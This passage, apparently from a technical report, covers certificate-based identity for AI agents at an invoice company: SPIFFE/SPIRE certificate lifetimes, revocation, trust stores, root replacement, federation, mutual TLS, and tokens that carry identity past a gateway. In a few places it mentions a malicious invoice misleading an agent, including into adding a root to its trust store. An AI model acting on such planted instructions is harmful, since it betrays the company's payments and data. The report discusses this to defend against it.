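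Let's Encrypt has offered 160-hour certificates since 15 January 2026, and webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026) reports that these certificates need no revocation information. SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default, and Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that uses the same lifetime.

Expiry stops a stolen credential from working even if nobody notices the theft. The thief who took METR's API key used it for three weeks, whereas a copied one-hour certificate would have expired within an hour. Revocation is still useful for an agent that can spend money, because an alarm might flag a fraudulent booking within a minute and the agent could make hundreds more before its certificate expired. Expiry also depends on the verifier's clock, so an intruder who can set the gateway's clock back can get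 it to accept an expired certificate.

### Choosing a lifetime for 10,000 agents

SPIRE renews a certificate once less than half of its lifetime remains. If *N* agents have certificates that last *T* seconds and their renewals are evenly spread, the CA signs 2*N*/*T* certificates a second. A stolen key is useful for at most *T*, and the first certificates expire *T*/2 after the CA stops working. For 10,000 agents:

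| Lifetime | Signatures per second | Longest use of a stolen key | First failures in a CA outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67 | 5 minutes | After 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5.6 | 1 hour | After 30 minutes |
| 6 hours | 0.93 | 6 hours | After 3 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.23 | 24 hours | After 12 hours |

The earlier estimate of three signatures a second was for hourly certificates renewed once an hour. Renewing them at half-life, every 30 minutes, doubles the load to about six. The load is much lower if the 50 agents on each machine share a certificate, but the company then can't block an individual agent.

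The last two columns are worst cases. A thief who copies a one-hour key at a random moment can use it for another 45 minutes on average, because the agent replaces the key after 30 minutes. In an outage, agents that were just about to renew fail after 30 minutes, and those that had just renewed keep working for the full hour.

For comparison, AWS, Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7* and Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Device Specifications* give these signing rates:

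| Device | P-256 signatures per second | RSA-2048 signatures per second | Share of P-256 capacity used at 5.6 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM, two newer HSMs | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Thales Luna 7, by model | 2,000–22,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.03–0.3% |
| YubiHSM 2, a small USB device | About 14 | About 7 | 41% |

Even the USB device can sign fast enough for one-hour certificates, unless it uses RSA-4096. It makes about eight signatures a second with P-384, the curve the company's root uses, but only about one with RSA-4096.

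These rates assume that requests arrive steadily. If the whole cluster restarts at once, all 10,000 agents request certificates together and then renew them together every half hour. The AWS pair could sign them all in under four seconds, but the USB device would need 20 minutes on P-384. Agents can avoid the later peaks by renewing at slightly random times. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default limit of 500 signatures a second per network address, which could slow a restart if a load balancer makes all the machines appear to share one address.

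The time the company needs to repair its CA is therefore a bigger constraint on how short certificate lifetimes can be than HSM speed is. Feldman and colleagues write that no lifetime is best for every deployment, because a longer one gives more time for repairs but exposes keys for longer. They also advise against certificates that greatly outlast the program they identify.

SPIRE's CA certificate lasts 24 hours by default, and an agent's certificate fails as soon as any certificate above it in the chain expires. A company that chooses 24-hour agent certificates must therefore lengthen the life of the CA certificate too. SPIFFE's sample configuration pairs six-hour certificates with a 72-hour CA certificate.

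### Outages from a stopped CA or an expired certificate

On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours because of a problem with a certificate linking its old and new roots (*Let's Encrypt's Generation Y Intermediates Go Live Today*, 2026). Existing certificates kept working. mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt issuance halted* (2026) points out that most clients renew a 90-day certificate with 30 days left, so few would have noticed. An equally long outage at the invoice company would outlast every one-hour certificate but no six-hour certificate.

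A certificate can also expire while the CA is working normally. On 21 May 2026, the software company TeamDynamix failed to replace a certificate that its internal services used to authenticate to each other. The company's *Backend Service Outage* (2026) reports that outgoing email and some automated workflow steps failed for 19 minutes. Logs from that period may have gaps, so an expired certificate can also leave investigators without part of the record they need.

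Automatic renewal reduces this risk but can stall unnoticed. In MIT Open Learning's *20260603 xPRO outage* (2026), the renewal program was waiting on an order that Let's Encrypt no longer recognised, and the certificate expired. An engineer restored the site an hour after the first alert by manually recreating the certificate.

That alert came too late, from a website that was already failing. The invoice company should raise an alarm when a certificate has less time left than it should in normal operation. For one-hour certificates, an alarm with 25 minutes left would allow a few minutes for a slow renewal and leave the rest for repairs. If staff typically need an hour, as at MIT, some agents will still stop working.

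A one-hour certificate lifetime still seems reasonable for the agents that book invoices, because a supplier's invoice can usually wait until the CA is back. But every agent depends on the gateway. Giving it a longer-lived certificate, with the key in a TPM, makes a CA outage less damaging while still preventing an intruder from extracting the key.

### An intruder who stays on the machine

The one-hour limit constrains only an intruder who copies a key and leaves. An intruder who still controls `finance-042` can copy each new certificate when the SPIRE agent delivers it. Shortening the lifetime to five minutes would just make the intruder copy more often.

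Some CAs accept a current certificate as sufficient proof for issuing the next one, so a thief who has copied an agent's private key and certificate can keep renewing from another computer. Each renewal should also use a new key, as SPIFFE systems do. If the agent kept its old key, the thief could use it with the new certificate, which isn't secret.

Kasselman and colleagues want the CA to check the agent and its environment at the start and at every renewal. For the invoice company, this could mean a fresh TPM quote every half hour. If the intruder's program appears in the machine's measurements at 09:20, the CA refuses the next renewal, and the last certificate runs out within the hour. At about half a second per quote, even a separate quote for each of the 50 agents on a machine would occupy its TPM for less than 30 seconds every half hour.

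The quote has to cover software that started after boot, but even then an intruder who loads no measured file will pass the check and keep receiving certificates. The check also can't detect when a malicious invoice has misled an approved agent, so the company needs a way to stop an agent whose credentials are valid.

### Stopping one agent

Suppose that at 09:20 an alarm shows the agent `/agent/invoice/7f3a` sending money to an unknown account. Its certificate is valid until 10:00. Stopping its container is an obvious first move, but Kubernetes may start a replacement, and a copied key would keep working elsewhere. The company has to take four further steps:

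| Step | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|
| Block the agent's name at the gateway | New connections with the current certificate until 10:00 |
| Close its open connections | Further bookings over a connection that the gateway accepted before the block |
| Cancel tokens obtained with its certificate | Access to outside services that never consult the gateway |
| Delete its registration entry in SPIRE | New certificates, which every component without the block will accept |

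The block comes first because it takes effect immediately. If the company closed the connections first, the agent could reconnect before the block was in place.

TLS normally checks a certificate only during the handshake, so a connection opened at 09:00 with a certificate that expires at 10:00 can still carry bookings at noon. A gateway that checks the caller's name against its block list on every request will refuse new bookings from a blocked caller, but a long-running call may continue until someone closes the connection. The gateway should also give every connection a maximum age, because otherwise a thief can use a one-hour certificate for much longer than an hour.

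Some services check each token with the authorisation server, so cancelling a token there stops its use at the next request. Others verify signed tokens themselves and will accept a cancelled token until it expires unless they are notified of the cancellation. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sending these notices through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for security notifications. A service that receives one should end the agent's sessions and discard its cached tokens, and it must not reuse earlier authorisation decisions that are no longer valid. SPIRE's own signed tokens expire after five minutes by default, so they soon stop working even without a notice.

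Deleting the entry stops renewals within about ten seconds at the default settings, but the agent keeps the certificate it already has in memory. If a program creates entries automatically for running containers, the company also has to remove the container, or the program may recreate the entry.

If all 10,000 agents share the name `/agent/invoice`, blocking it stops every one of them. The company could instead ban the machine's SPIRE agent, which stops renewals for all 50 invoice agents on that machine. SPIRE also has an "evict" command, but an evicted machine can attest again, so the company needs to use the ban after a break-in.

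### Revoking an issuing CA

If someone steals the Agent Issuing CA's key, the company can't wait for the CA's certificate to expire, because it may have years left. Housley's standard therefore forbids CA certificates from carrying the marker that lets software skip revocation checks. The company has to add the CA to the root's revocation list, which requires three key holders to meet and sign a new list.

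The components then have to fetch the new revocation list. If the root normally publishes a list every six months, a component may keep using the old one until it expires and accept forged certificates for months. The company should have components check for a new list at least daily, or send them an emergency list directly.

Revocation also invalidates the genuine agents' certificates all at once. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) describes this effect on the public web, where GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates after an error in its documentation. Browsers began to warn visitors away from sites that no attacker had compromised, including government sites.

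To avoid such an outage, the company can create a new issuing CA, give every agent a new certificate, and only then revoke the old CA. Reissuing the certificates would take 28 minutes under the limit of six signatures a second mentioned earlier as a guard against forgery, so the company should be able to raise that limit in an emergency. If the thief is already booking invoices, it makes more sense to revoke the old CA first and accept the outage.

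Where SPIRE's own CA certificate is in the trust bundle, an administrator can follow the same sequence with SPIRE commands: prepare a new CA, activate it, mark the old one as tainted, and revoke the old one, which removes it from the bundle. Each component must receive the new CA before the administrator activates it. Marfeel's *Infrastructure Issues* reports a full service disruption of about half an hour after a renewed internal CA was distributed incorrectly. Switching to the backup infrastructure didn't help because it relied on the same CA.

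### Revoking a TPM manufacturer's certificate

Someone who stole a TPM manufacturer's signing key could certify the endorsement key of a software imitation of a TPM, which would then pass as a genuine chip. The company can respond by removing that manufacturer's CA from the list of CAs that its SPIRE server accepts.

All genuine TPMs that depend on that CA then fail their next attestation too. If the company recorded the endorsement keys of its 200 machines on delivery, it can accept those keys individually and keep the machines running. This isn't safe if the fault is in the chips, as with ROCA, because the recorded keys may be weak.

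Removing the CA affects only future attestations. An imitation that has already passed attestation still has a certificate from the company and may be able to renew it. The company therefore has to find every machine it admitted by trusting that manufacturer, and ban those it can't match to its own hardware.

The company may also have to learn of the theft from the news. Housley notes that some factory-installed device certificates never expire, and that a manufacturer that has marked them as having no revocation information cannot notify verifiers of a compromise. The company's SPIRE server might therefore never receive a warning through the certificates, so the company should subscribe to its TPM manufacturers' security notices.

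## Which authorities each component trusts

Revocation doesn't help against an intruder who can change a component's list of roots. An intruder who adds their own root to the ledger server's trust store can sign a certificate for `spiffe://example.internal/gateway` on a laptop. The ledger will accept it unless the rule that ties this name to the Gateway Issuing CA checks that CA's public key. Checking the CA's name isn't enough, because the intruder can give their own CA the same name. The attack doesn't involve the company's root key, so the HSM and the card holders can't prevent it.

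Root certificates are public, so a trust store needs protection against changes but not against reading. The company can make the trust store read-only for the program that uses it. This matters most for an agent with a shell tool, because a malicious invoice could otherwise lead the agent to add a root to its own trust store. The company can also collect a digest of each component's trust store and raise an alarm if one differs from the approved version.

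### How a root reaches a component

The company can deliver its root in three ways:

| Route | What authenticates the root the first time | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine image | The build team compares the root's fingerprint with the key ceremony's log | Anyone who can alter the build or the stored image |
| Configuration system | The configuration system's existing login to the machine | That system's administrators |
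| SPIRE's workload interface | The bundle that the company installed with the SPIRE agent | Administrators of the SPIRE server, and anyone who controls the machine |

A component can't safely fetch its first root certificate over the connection that the certificate is meant to protect, so the certificate has to arrive by a separate path. The build team can check it against the fingerprint that the witnesses wrote down at the key ceremony.

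After that, SPIRE can deliver changes automatically. Its agent receives new bundles over its authenticated connection to the server and passes them to the programs on its machine. Some deployments depend on this because their roots change so often that a copy in a machine image would soon be out of date. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes SPIRE's CAs as a rolling set that lasts for days, in contrast to ten-year root keys in a safe. The invoice company's offline root lasts for years, so it can go in the image.

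Each SPIFFE bundle should have a sequence number, which shows whether it is newer than another, and a suggested refresh interval. SPIFFE recommends a default of about five minutes, because the interval determines how quickly the withdrawal of a key reaches components. An empty bundle means that the trust domain has withdrawn all its keys, so components must reject every certificate from it. They must do the same if they don't recognise any of the key types in the bundle. If the company replaced its P-384 root with ML-DSA alone, older software would treat the bundle as empty and reject every peer.

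### Common mistakes

#### The internal root in the system store

An operating system has a general list of trusted roots, which browsers and many other programs use to check websites. Adding the internal root to this list lets those programs accept internal servers without further configuration, but they will also accept certificates the company's CA issues for outside sites, such as a bank or mail provider. Someone who stole the tool-issuing key and could redirect a machine's traffic could then impersonate any website to that machine, unless name constraints limit the names for which the CA's certificates are valid.

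Browser sessions in AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, trust only public CAs by default. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026) announced in March that customers could supply their own roots for the browser and for the tool that runs code. According to AWS's *Configure Root Certificate Authority for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser*, a customer's root goes into the session's operating-system store, where any network client in the sandbox can use it. A company needs this if its proxy decrypts web traffic and presents its own certificate for every site, but it is more trust than an agent needs to open one internal site.

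AgentCore checks the root certificate's format and dates, but these don't show whose it is, so someone who can overwrite the stored certificate can choose the root that later sessions trust. Roots can't change during a session, so the company would have to end every open session to remove a compromised root.

Solace Agent Mesh, a platform that connects agents through a message broker, has separate CA settings for identity providers, language models and MCP servers, and no global setting. Solace's *Configuring TLS* explains that a global list "would silently expand trust beyond the surface that needed it".

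#### Public roots for internal servers

It is a mistake to accept certificates from public CAs for internal servers. Solace has similar-looking CA file settings for identity providers and MCP servers, but the first adds to the system's list of trusted roots and the second replaces it. If an administrator enters the company's root in both, Solace will still accept public CAs for the identity provider but not for the MCP server.

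If a client trusts public CAs, an attacker who briefly controlled the DNS records for an identity provider at `login.example.com` could obtain a public certificate and impersonate the server. The risk is small for a server under `.internal`, because public CAs may not issue certificates for such names. Configuring a gateway to accept public roots for client certificates without checking names is a worse error, because the gateway then admits anyone with a public certificate that allows client authentication.

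AgentCore Identity, which obtains tokens for agents, used to require public certificates for identity providers on a customer's private network. AWS's *Connect to private identity providers* told customers with a private CA to put a load balancer with a public certificate in front of the identity provider. Amazon added support for private CAs in November 2026, according to AiSeek's *AgentCore Identity adds private CA support for custom OAuth providers* (2026), which summarizes an AWS post. The customer stores a CA file, and AgentCore Identity checks the identity provider's certificate against it. This check protects the secret that AgentCore Identity sends to the identity provider when it requests a token.

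The file can contain several CA certificates, so a customer can list both the old and new roots while replacing one with the other. The file can be up to 16 KB, which is ample for P-384 roots. Two ML-DSA-65 roots, at about 7.5 KB each, would almost fill it.

#### Verification switched off

Developers often turn off certificate verification to use a test server with a self-signed certificate, and the setting can remain in production. In Solace Agent Mesh, setting `insecure_skip_verify` to true for an identity provider overrides any CA configured alongside it. An auditor who sees the right root in the configuration could wrongly conclude that the software uses it. The software logs a warning when it starts, and it refuses to start if verification is on but the CA file is unreadable.

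Setting the environment variable `SAM_MCP_CONNECTOR_TLS_VERIFY=false` disables TLS verification for every networked MCP connector that doesn't have its own `verify` setting. Verification is on by default, but an explicit `verify: true` on a connector keeps it on even when this variable is false.

An agent that doesn't verify the server's certificate still encrypts its traffic, but it can't tell who is at the other end. An attacker who redirects the connection can read what the agent sends, such as suppliers' bank details, and return false tool results to the model. If the agent uses a bearer token, the attacker can also steal the token and use it on the real server. Mutual TLS prevents this reuse because the agent proves its identity with a signature that is valid for only one connection.

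A release test can point each agent at a server whose certificate comes from an unlisted root and block the release if the agent connects. This works better than reading configuration files, which won't reveal a variable set elsewhere.

### Replacing a root without an outage

The company replaces its root in this order:

1. It adds the new root to every trust store, beside the old one, and confirms that every component has it.
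2. The new root signs new issuing CAs, and the components renew their certificates under them.
3. Once no component uses a certificate under the old root, the company removes that root everywhere.

Between the first and last steps, components accept both roots, so it doesn't matter which of them renews first. Each departure from the order has a different effect:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Issuing under the new root before distributing it | Components without the new root reject each agent as it renews, which with one-hour certificates means all of them within 30 minutes |
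| Giving the new root to the gateway but not to the agents | The agents reject the gateway once it renews |
| Removing the old root too early | Components reject peers that haven't renewed |
| Never removing the old root | Anyone who obtains the old key can still forge identities |

Certificate lifetimes determine how long the company must wait before removing the old key. The agents are ready within the hour, but a gateway with a 30-day certificate could delay the removal for a month unless the company replaces that certificate early. SPIRL's *Signing Key Rotation* warns that marking the old key as tainted triggers early renewal of certificates but not of signed tokens, which renew only near expiry. If the company removes the old key too soon, any component rejected as a result recovers when it fetches a new certificate.

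The wait after distributing a new key depends on the refresh interval. For partners in other trust domains, SPIFFE recommends publishing the key three to five intervals before using it, which is 15 to 25 minutes with a five-minute interval. SPIFFE's sample root replacement would not meet this recommendation. Its refresh interval is 28 days, so the wait should be 84 to 140 days, but the new root is published only 45 days before the old one expires. A component that missed one refresh might not fetch the new root until 56 days after publication.

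The company should also rebuild its stored machine images before it removes the old root. A machine started from an old image has only the old root, so after a replacement it can't verify the SPIRE server and never gets a certificate.

If one tool server can't receive the new root in time, the company can cross-sign, which means the old root signs an additional certificate for the new Gateway Issuing CA's public key. The gateway sends this certificate along with its own, so the tool server can follow the chain to the old root while other components follow it to the new one. HashiCorp's tutorial for its Vault CA software includes a cross-signed intermediate and a bridge between the two roots as optional steps. The bridge would fail at the invoice company because it places two CA certificates below the old root, whose path length limit allows only one.

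Replacing a root can still take a lot of work. Istio is software that manages connections between services. Replacing its root could once take more than four rollouts across its control software and all workloads, according to Tetrate's *Zero-Downtime Root Certificate Rotation in Istio*. Teleport's *Certificate Authority Rotation* describes a product that splits the job into phases and lets administrators return to the old CA at any point before the final phase. Pausing before that phase gives the company time to find a component it missed.

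### A supplier's agent calls the ledger

Suppose a supplier's agent, `spiffe://supplier.example/agent/billing`, needs to look up whether an invoice has been paid on the company's ledger server. The supplier runs its own CA, which the ledger doesn't yet trust. In this simplified example, the agent connects to the ledger directly instead of through the gateway.

Adding the supplier's root to the ledger's existing bundle would work, but it would also let the supplier's CA sign a certificate for `spiffe://example.internal/gateway` that the ledger would accept. SPIFFE therefore forbids merging bundles from different trust domains. Its alternative is federation, in which each partner's roots stay tied to that partner's trust domain:

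1. An administrator configures the company's SPIRE server with the address of the supplier's bundle, the method for authenticating that address, and the trust domain `supplier.example`. The name has to come from this configuration because the bundle doesn't contain it.
2. The SPIRE server downloads the bundle and checks regularly for updates.
3. The ledger's registration entry lists `supplier.example`, so the ledger receives the supplier's bundle separately from the company's own. Components without this setting don't receive it.
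4. When the supplier's agent connects, the ledger reads the trust domain in its certificate and checks the chain against the supplier's bundle.
5. The ledger's rules decide whether this agent may see this invoice.

If the supplier's CA now signs a false gateway certificate, the ledger checks it against the company's bundle because the certificate carries the name `example.internal`, and the check fails. The supplier's agent in turn needs the company's bundle to verify the ledger, so partners typically set up federation in both directions, as Teleport's *SPIFFE Federation* notes.

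The company can authenticate the first download in two ways. The supplier's server can present an ordinary public web certificate, which requires little setup, but an attacker who took over the server's DNS name could supply false roots, though only for identities in `supplier.example`. Or the server can present a SPIFFE certificate, which the company verifies with an initial bundle that the supplier handed over separately. The company then uses the most recent bundle to verify later downloads. AGNTCY's *Federation Bundle Profiles*, documentation for an agent directory that supports both methods, notes that the SPIFFE method requires TLS passthrough, so a load balancer in front of the server can't decrypt the connection.

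The company's trust domain, `example.internal`, could have the same name as the supplier's, because any company can use that name. A component can keep only one bundle for each name, so a company that expects to federate should name its trust domain after a domain it has registered.

Cross-signing is the older way to link two organisations. The company's root would sign a certificate for the supplier's issuing CA, making that CA part of the company's hierarchy. Components that follow SPIFFE's rules would still reject the supplier's genuine agent, because they have no bundle for `supplier.example`. Unless a name constraint prevented it, they would also accept a false gateway certificate from the supplier's CA, because it chains to the company's root. Cross-signing is also harder to undo. The company can end a federation by deleting a bundle and closing open connections, but a cross-signed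 CA remains valid until it expires or its revocation reaches every component.

Even with federation, the ledger depends on how carefully the supplier issues its certificates. If one of the supplier's administrators can assign `/agent/billing` to any program, the company cannot detect it. The ledger should therefore let that identity read the supplier's own invoices and nothing else.

The IETF draft *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (July 2026) would let a component find a partner's roots without an administrator first configuring their address. It authenticates which roots belong to `supplier.example` but deliberately doesn't determine whether anyone should trust that domain. The company would still need its own list of trusted partners, since an attacker can also register a domain and publish roots for it.

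### Trust by default and zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach in which a program gets no access just for being inside the company's network. Feldman and colleagues argue that a protected perimeter stopped working once software moved to rented machines, and that companies can't fully trust their own software or staff either. They list "exorcising implicit trust" among SPIFFE's original aims. Accepting every certificate under one root by default might seem to bring that trust back, with the certificate hierarchy as a new perimeter.

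A valid certificate chain should only authenticate a caller. The ledger can then identify the caller and still refuse every request that no rule allows. The objection does hold for a server that authorises every caller with a valid chain. Le Fil IA's *Gouvernez l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) summarises an AWS guide to an arrangement that separates the two steps, in which a gateway checks a deny-by-default policy before it lists tools or passes on a call.

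The choice of roots is just as important when every request is checked, because the rules depend on the caller's name. An intruder who adds a root to the ledger's trust store can connect as the gateway and make any booking the gateway is allowed to make. The company should therefore require a second person to approve changes to a trust store, as it does for SPIRE registration entries.

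## Authentication between agent, gateway and tool server

When the invoice agent books its €4,200 invoice, the request travels over two connections, one from the agent to the gateway and one from the gateway to the ledger server. Each connection starts with its own mutual TLS handshake.

### The handshake, message by message

The current version of the protocol is TLS 1.3, whose latest text the IETF published in July 2026. Leaving out a message for minor settings, the agent and the gateway exchange the following:

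| | Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ClientHello | Agent | A random value and a temporary public key |
| 2 | ServerHello | Gateway | Its own random value and temporary public key |
| 3 | CertificateRequest | Gateway | A request for the agent's certificate |
| 4 | Certificate | Gateway | The certificates of the gateway and its issuing CA |
| 5 | CertificateVerify | Gateway | A signature over messages 1–4 |
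| 6 | Finished | Gateway | A code over messages 1–5, computed with the connection's keys |
| 7 | Certificate | Agent | The certificates of the agent and its issuing CA |
| 8 | CertificateVerify | Agent | A signature over messages 1–7 |
| 9 | Finished | Agent | A code over messages 1–8, computed with the connection's keys |

After message 2, both sides can compute the same encryption keys. They encrypt everything from message 3 onwards, so someone watching the network can't read the names in the certificates. If the gateway leaves out message 3, the agent doesn't send a certificate and the connection is ordinary TLS. An agent without a certificate can answer message 3 with an empty message 7. A gateway that treats client certificates as optional will then continue with an anonymous caller, so the company has to make them mandatory.

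Each signature covers a fixed text that names the signer's role, such as "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify", followed by a digest of the earlier messages. The gateway uses one key both as a server towards the agents and as a client towards the ledger, and the fixed text prevents anyone from reusing the gateway's signatures from one role in the other.

The agent's signature also covers the gateway's certificate, which protects against the kind of relay attack that works on a TPM quote. Suppose an agent connects to a malicious tool server, which opens its own connection to the gateway and forwards the agent's signature. The two connections have different random values, temporary keys and server certificates, so the gateway rejects the signature. If the malicious server instead forwards every message unchanged, the gateway accepts the signature, but the server doesn't have the connection's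 keys, so it can't read or alter the booking.

Client certificates don't add a round trip, because the agent can send messages 7 to 9 and its first request together. They do require the agent to create one more signature and the gateway to check that signature and the agent's certificate chain. An agent that keeps its connection open does this once for many calls.

#### Two shortcuts

TLS resumption lets an agent reconnect faster. After the first handshake, the gateway gives the agent a ticket, which the agent can use to open another connection without certificates or signatures. This helps a gateway whose key is in a TPM, because TPMs sign slowly. If a network fault broke all 10,000 connections and the TPM made ten signatures a second, restoring them with full handshakes would take about 17 minutes.

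A ticket can be valid for up to seven days, so an agent with a one-hour certificate could keep reconnecting for days after the certificate expires. The gateway can also issue a new ticket on each connection, which extends the access indefinitely. The IETF standard recommends a limit that takes into account the certificate's lifetime and the chance of revocation. The simplest rule for the company is that a ticket expires when the agent's certificate does.

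The other shortcut, early data, lets an agent with a ticket send a request along with message 1. An attacker who records that request may be able to resend it to the gateway, because its encryption doesn't depend on the gateway's new random value. The ledger could then receive the €4,200 booking twice. The gateway should refuse early data for any call that changes something.

### Checking the expected name

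The agent and the gateway each have four checks to make on the other's certificate, besides verifying the signature in the handshake:

| Check | Agent, on the gateway's certificate | Gateway, on the agent's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Leads to a root in the bundle for `example.internal` | The same |
| Time | Every certificate in the chain is currently valid | The same |
| Usage | Permits server authentication and doesn't belong to a CA | Permits client authentication and doesn't belong to a CA |
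| Name | Is exactly `spiffe://example.internal/gateway` | Is on the gateway's list of callers, such as `spiffe://example.internal/agent/invoice` |

The name check is the easiest to leave out. A TLS library usually compares a server's DNS name with the address the client wanted to reach, but the developer has to specify which SPIFFE ID to expect. For client certificates, the library typically checks no name, so the developer has to add that check too. Connections still succeed in ordinary tests when these checks are missing.

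Without the name check, any component with a certificate from the internal CA can be accepted in place of another. An intruder who controls the mail server and can redirect traffic could use the mail server's genuine certificate to pose as the gateway and collect suppliers' bank details from the agents. The usage check wouldn't prevent this, because the mail server's certificate also permits server authentication. If the ledger accepts any internal certificate, any of the 10,000 agents can connect to it directly and bypass the gateway's rules.

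SPIFFE's Go library requires the developer to choose a rule for which names to accept. `AuthorizeID` accepts one name, `AuthorizeMemberOf` accepts any name in a trust domain, and `AuthorizeAny` accepts every name. The ledger should have a single caller, so only `AuthorizeID` is narrow enough.

Aklivity's *mTLS*, a guide to a gateway product for agents, warns about this error, noting that a trusted chain "says nothing about which agent connected". But its sample configuration could still lead to it, because it gives the role `agent` to every certificate from one named CA. If the invoice company used a single issuing CA, that rule would treat the mail server as an agent. With a separate Agent Issuing CA, the rule would admit only agents, but it would admit every kind, including a half-finished one.

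The sample also takes the caller's identity from the certificate's subject field, which SPIFFE certificates can leave empty. Aklivity's software can also match on alternative names, which the company should use to require the full SPIFFE ID. A good release test is to connect to each component with a valid certificate in the wrong name and block the release if any component accepts a request.

### The break at the gateway

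The gateway has to decrypt the agent's request to apply its rules, so the agent's TLS connection ends there. The gateway then opens a separate connection to the ledger with its own certificate. The ledger receives a booking from `spiffe://example.internal/gateway` with no evidence of which agent asked for it. Kasselman and colleagues describe the same problem at load balancers, service meshes and other intermediaries that end TLS connections.

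A gateway could instead pass the encrypted connection straight through to the ledger. That would preserve the agent's identity, but the gateway couldn't read the calls, so it couldn't enforce a limit on amounts. The company therefore needs another way to tell the ledger which agent is calling.

#### A forwarded header

The gateway can write the agent's SPIFFE ID into an HTTP header, a labelled line at the start of the request. Envoy, a widely used proxy, uses the `X-Forwarded-Client-Cert` header for this. This is safe only if the gateway deletes any such header that an agent sends and the ledger accepts the header only from the gateway. Otherwise, an agent can impersonate another by putting that agent's ID in the header.

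The header requires no changes to the agents, but the ledger has to accept whatever the gateway writes in it, so an intruder who controls the gateway can attribute any booking to any agent.

#### Identity tokens and proof tokens

The WIMSE working group has designed credentials that pass through intermediaries. A Workload Identity Token ties the agent's identifier to a public key, as a certificate does, but it uses the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, a signed text that fits in an HTTP header. For each request, the agent also signs a short-lived Workload Proof Token with the matching private key. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the proof contains

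- the intended recipient;
- an expiry time;
- a unique identifier;
- a hash of the identity token.

The ledger checks the issuer's signature on the identity token and uses the public key inside it to verify the proof. A gateway can forward the identity token and the proof, but it can't create a proof for an agent that sent nothing. But none of the proof's four fields covers the booking, so a compromised gateway could change €4,200 to €42,000 and attach the agent's genuine proof. The agent can reduce this risk by including in the proof a hash of another token that states the amount.

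#### Signed HTTP messages

The agent can also sign the request. In WIMSE's profile of HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, the signature covers the method (such as POST), the path, a digest of the body and the identity token. An MCP call carries the tool's name and arguments in the body, so the gateway can't alter the amount or the supplier without invalidating the signature.

Kasselman and colleagues warn that the signed path doesn't include the server's name. Unless the agent signs the name separately, someone could send a booking meant for a test ledger to the production ledger, which uses the same path.

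If the ledger stores the signed message and the identity token, an auditor can verify later that the agent's key signed this exact booking. Mutual TLS can't provide this evidence. The ledger couldn't have forged the signature, although an intruder who used the agent's key could have produced it.

A gateway that renames tools or removes fields changes the message body and breaks the signature. It would have to forward both the agent's original message and its own version.

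#### Limiting replay

A signed message or a proof token isn't tied to a TLS connection, so someone who finds a copy in a log can try to send it again. Kasselman and colleagues list short lifetimes, restrictions on the recipient, and checks of nonces or unique identifiers as the usual defences. Even with a one-minute lifetime, a message or token can be replayed until it expires, unless the ledger records the identifiers it has already accepted.

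Storing the message identifiers takes little memory. If the agents make 1,000 calls a second and each message is valid for 60 seconds, the ledger has to store 60,000 identifiers, or about one megabyte at 16 bytes each. If the ledger runs on several machines, they have to share this list, or each machine will accept the same message once. The ledger should also refuse to book the same invoice number twice, which blocks duplicates from legitimate retries as well as from attacks.

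| Method | What the ledger can verify about the agent | What a compromised gateway can still do | What limits replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded header | Nothing beyond the gateway's assertion | Invent agents and bookings | The TLS connection to the gateway |
| Identity and proof tokens | The agent's key made a recent proof for this ledger | Change the contents of a booking | Expiry, recipient and unique identifier |
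| Signed HTTP message | The agent's key signed this method, path and body | Delay or discard a booking | Expiry, the server's name and a nonce, if the agent signs them and the ledger checks them |

All three still need mutual TLS underneath to encrypt the request and keep other components from connecting to the ledger. A forwarded header is probably enough for calls that only read data. For bookings, signed messages seem worth the effort, but they protect against a compromised gateway only if the ledger rejects every unsigned booking.

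### Adding the user

The certificate identifies the invoice agent but not the accountant who asked for the booking. An OAuth access token can identify both. In the scheme Kasselman and colleagues describe, the token's `client_id` field names the agent, `sub` names the user, `aud` names the service that may accept the token, and `scope` lists what it permits. The ledger can then use both identities to decide whether to allow the booking.

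The accountant approves the access in a browser, and the authorization server then gives the agent a one-time code. The agent logs in to the authorization server with its certificate instead of a stored password and exchanges the code for a token. The agent never receives the accountant's credentials.

#### Token exchange

A token issued for the gateway should not work at the ledger, because anyone who obtained it at one service could otherwise use it at the next. The gateway therefore trades it for a new one. In the OAuth standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, the gateway sends the authorization server a subject token, which shows on whose behalf the request is made, and optionally an actor token, which shows who is acting. The server checks its policy and returns a token for the ledger, often with a narrower scope. Its main fields could be:

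```
aud  https://ledger.example.internal
sub  accountant-17
act  { sub: spiffe://example.internal/agent/invoice }
```

The ledger may consist of several small services. If they passed the access token to one another, an attacker who found it in a log could use it to start a new booking for a larger amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one transaction with its original details.

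#### The Kagenti demonstration

Red Hat has built a working example with Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents on Kubernetes. A user called Alice asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document. Every connection between services uses mutual TLS with SPIFFE certificates, while tokens and messages carry the names of Alice and the agent:

| Connection | Client certificate | User and agent information |
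|---|---|---|
| Browser to user service | None, ordinary TLS | Alice's login token |
| User service to agent service | User service | Alice delegates to `summarizer-tech` |
| Agent service to document service | Agent service | A token naming `summarizer-tech` and Alice |
| Document service to policy service | Document service | A query about Alice and `summarizer-tech` |

The exchange takes place just before the request reaches the agent service:

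1. Alice logs in through Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and receives a token.
2. Her request goes to the agent service, where an Envoy proxy intercepts it.
3. The proxy sends Alice's token to Keycloak and receives a new one that names both Alice and the agent.
4. The agent service forwards the new token to the document service.
5. The document service verifies Keycloak's signature and asks the policy service for a decision.

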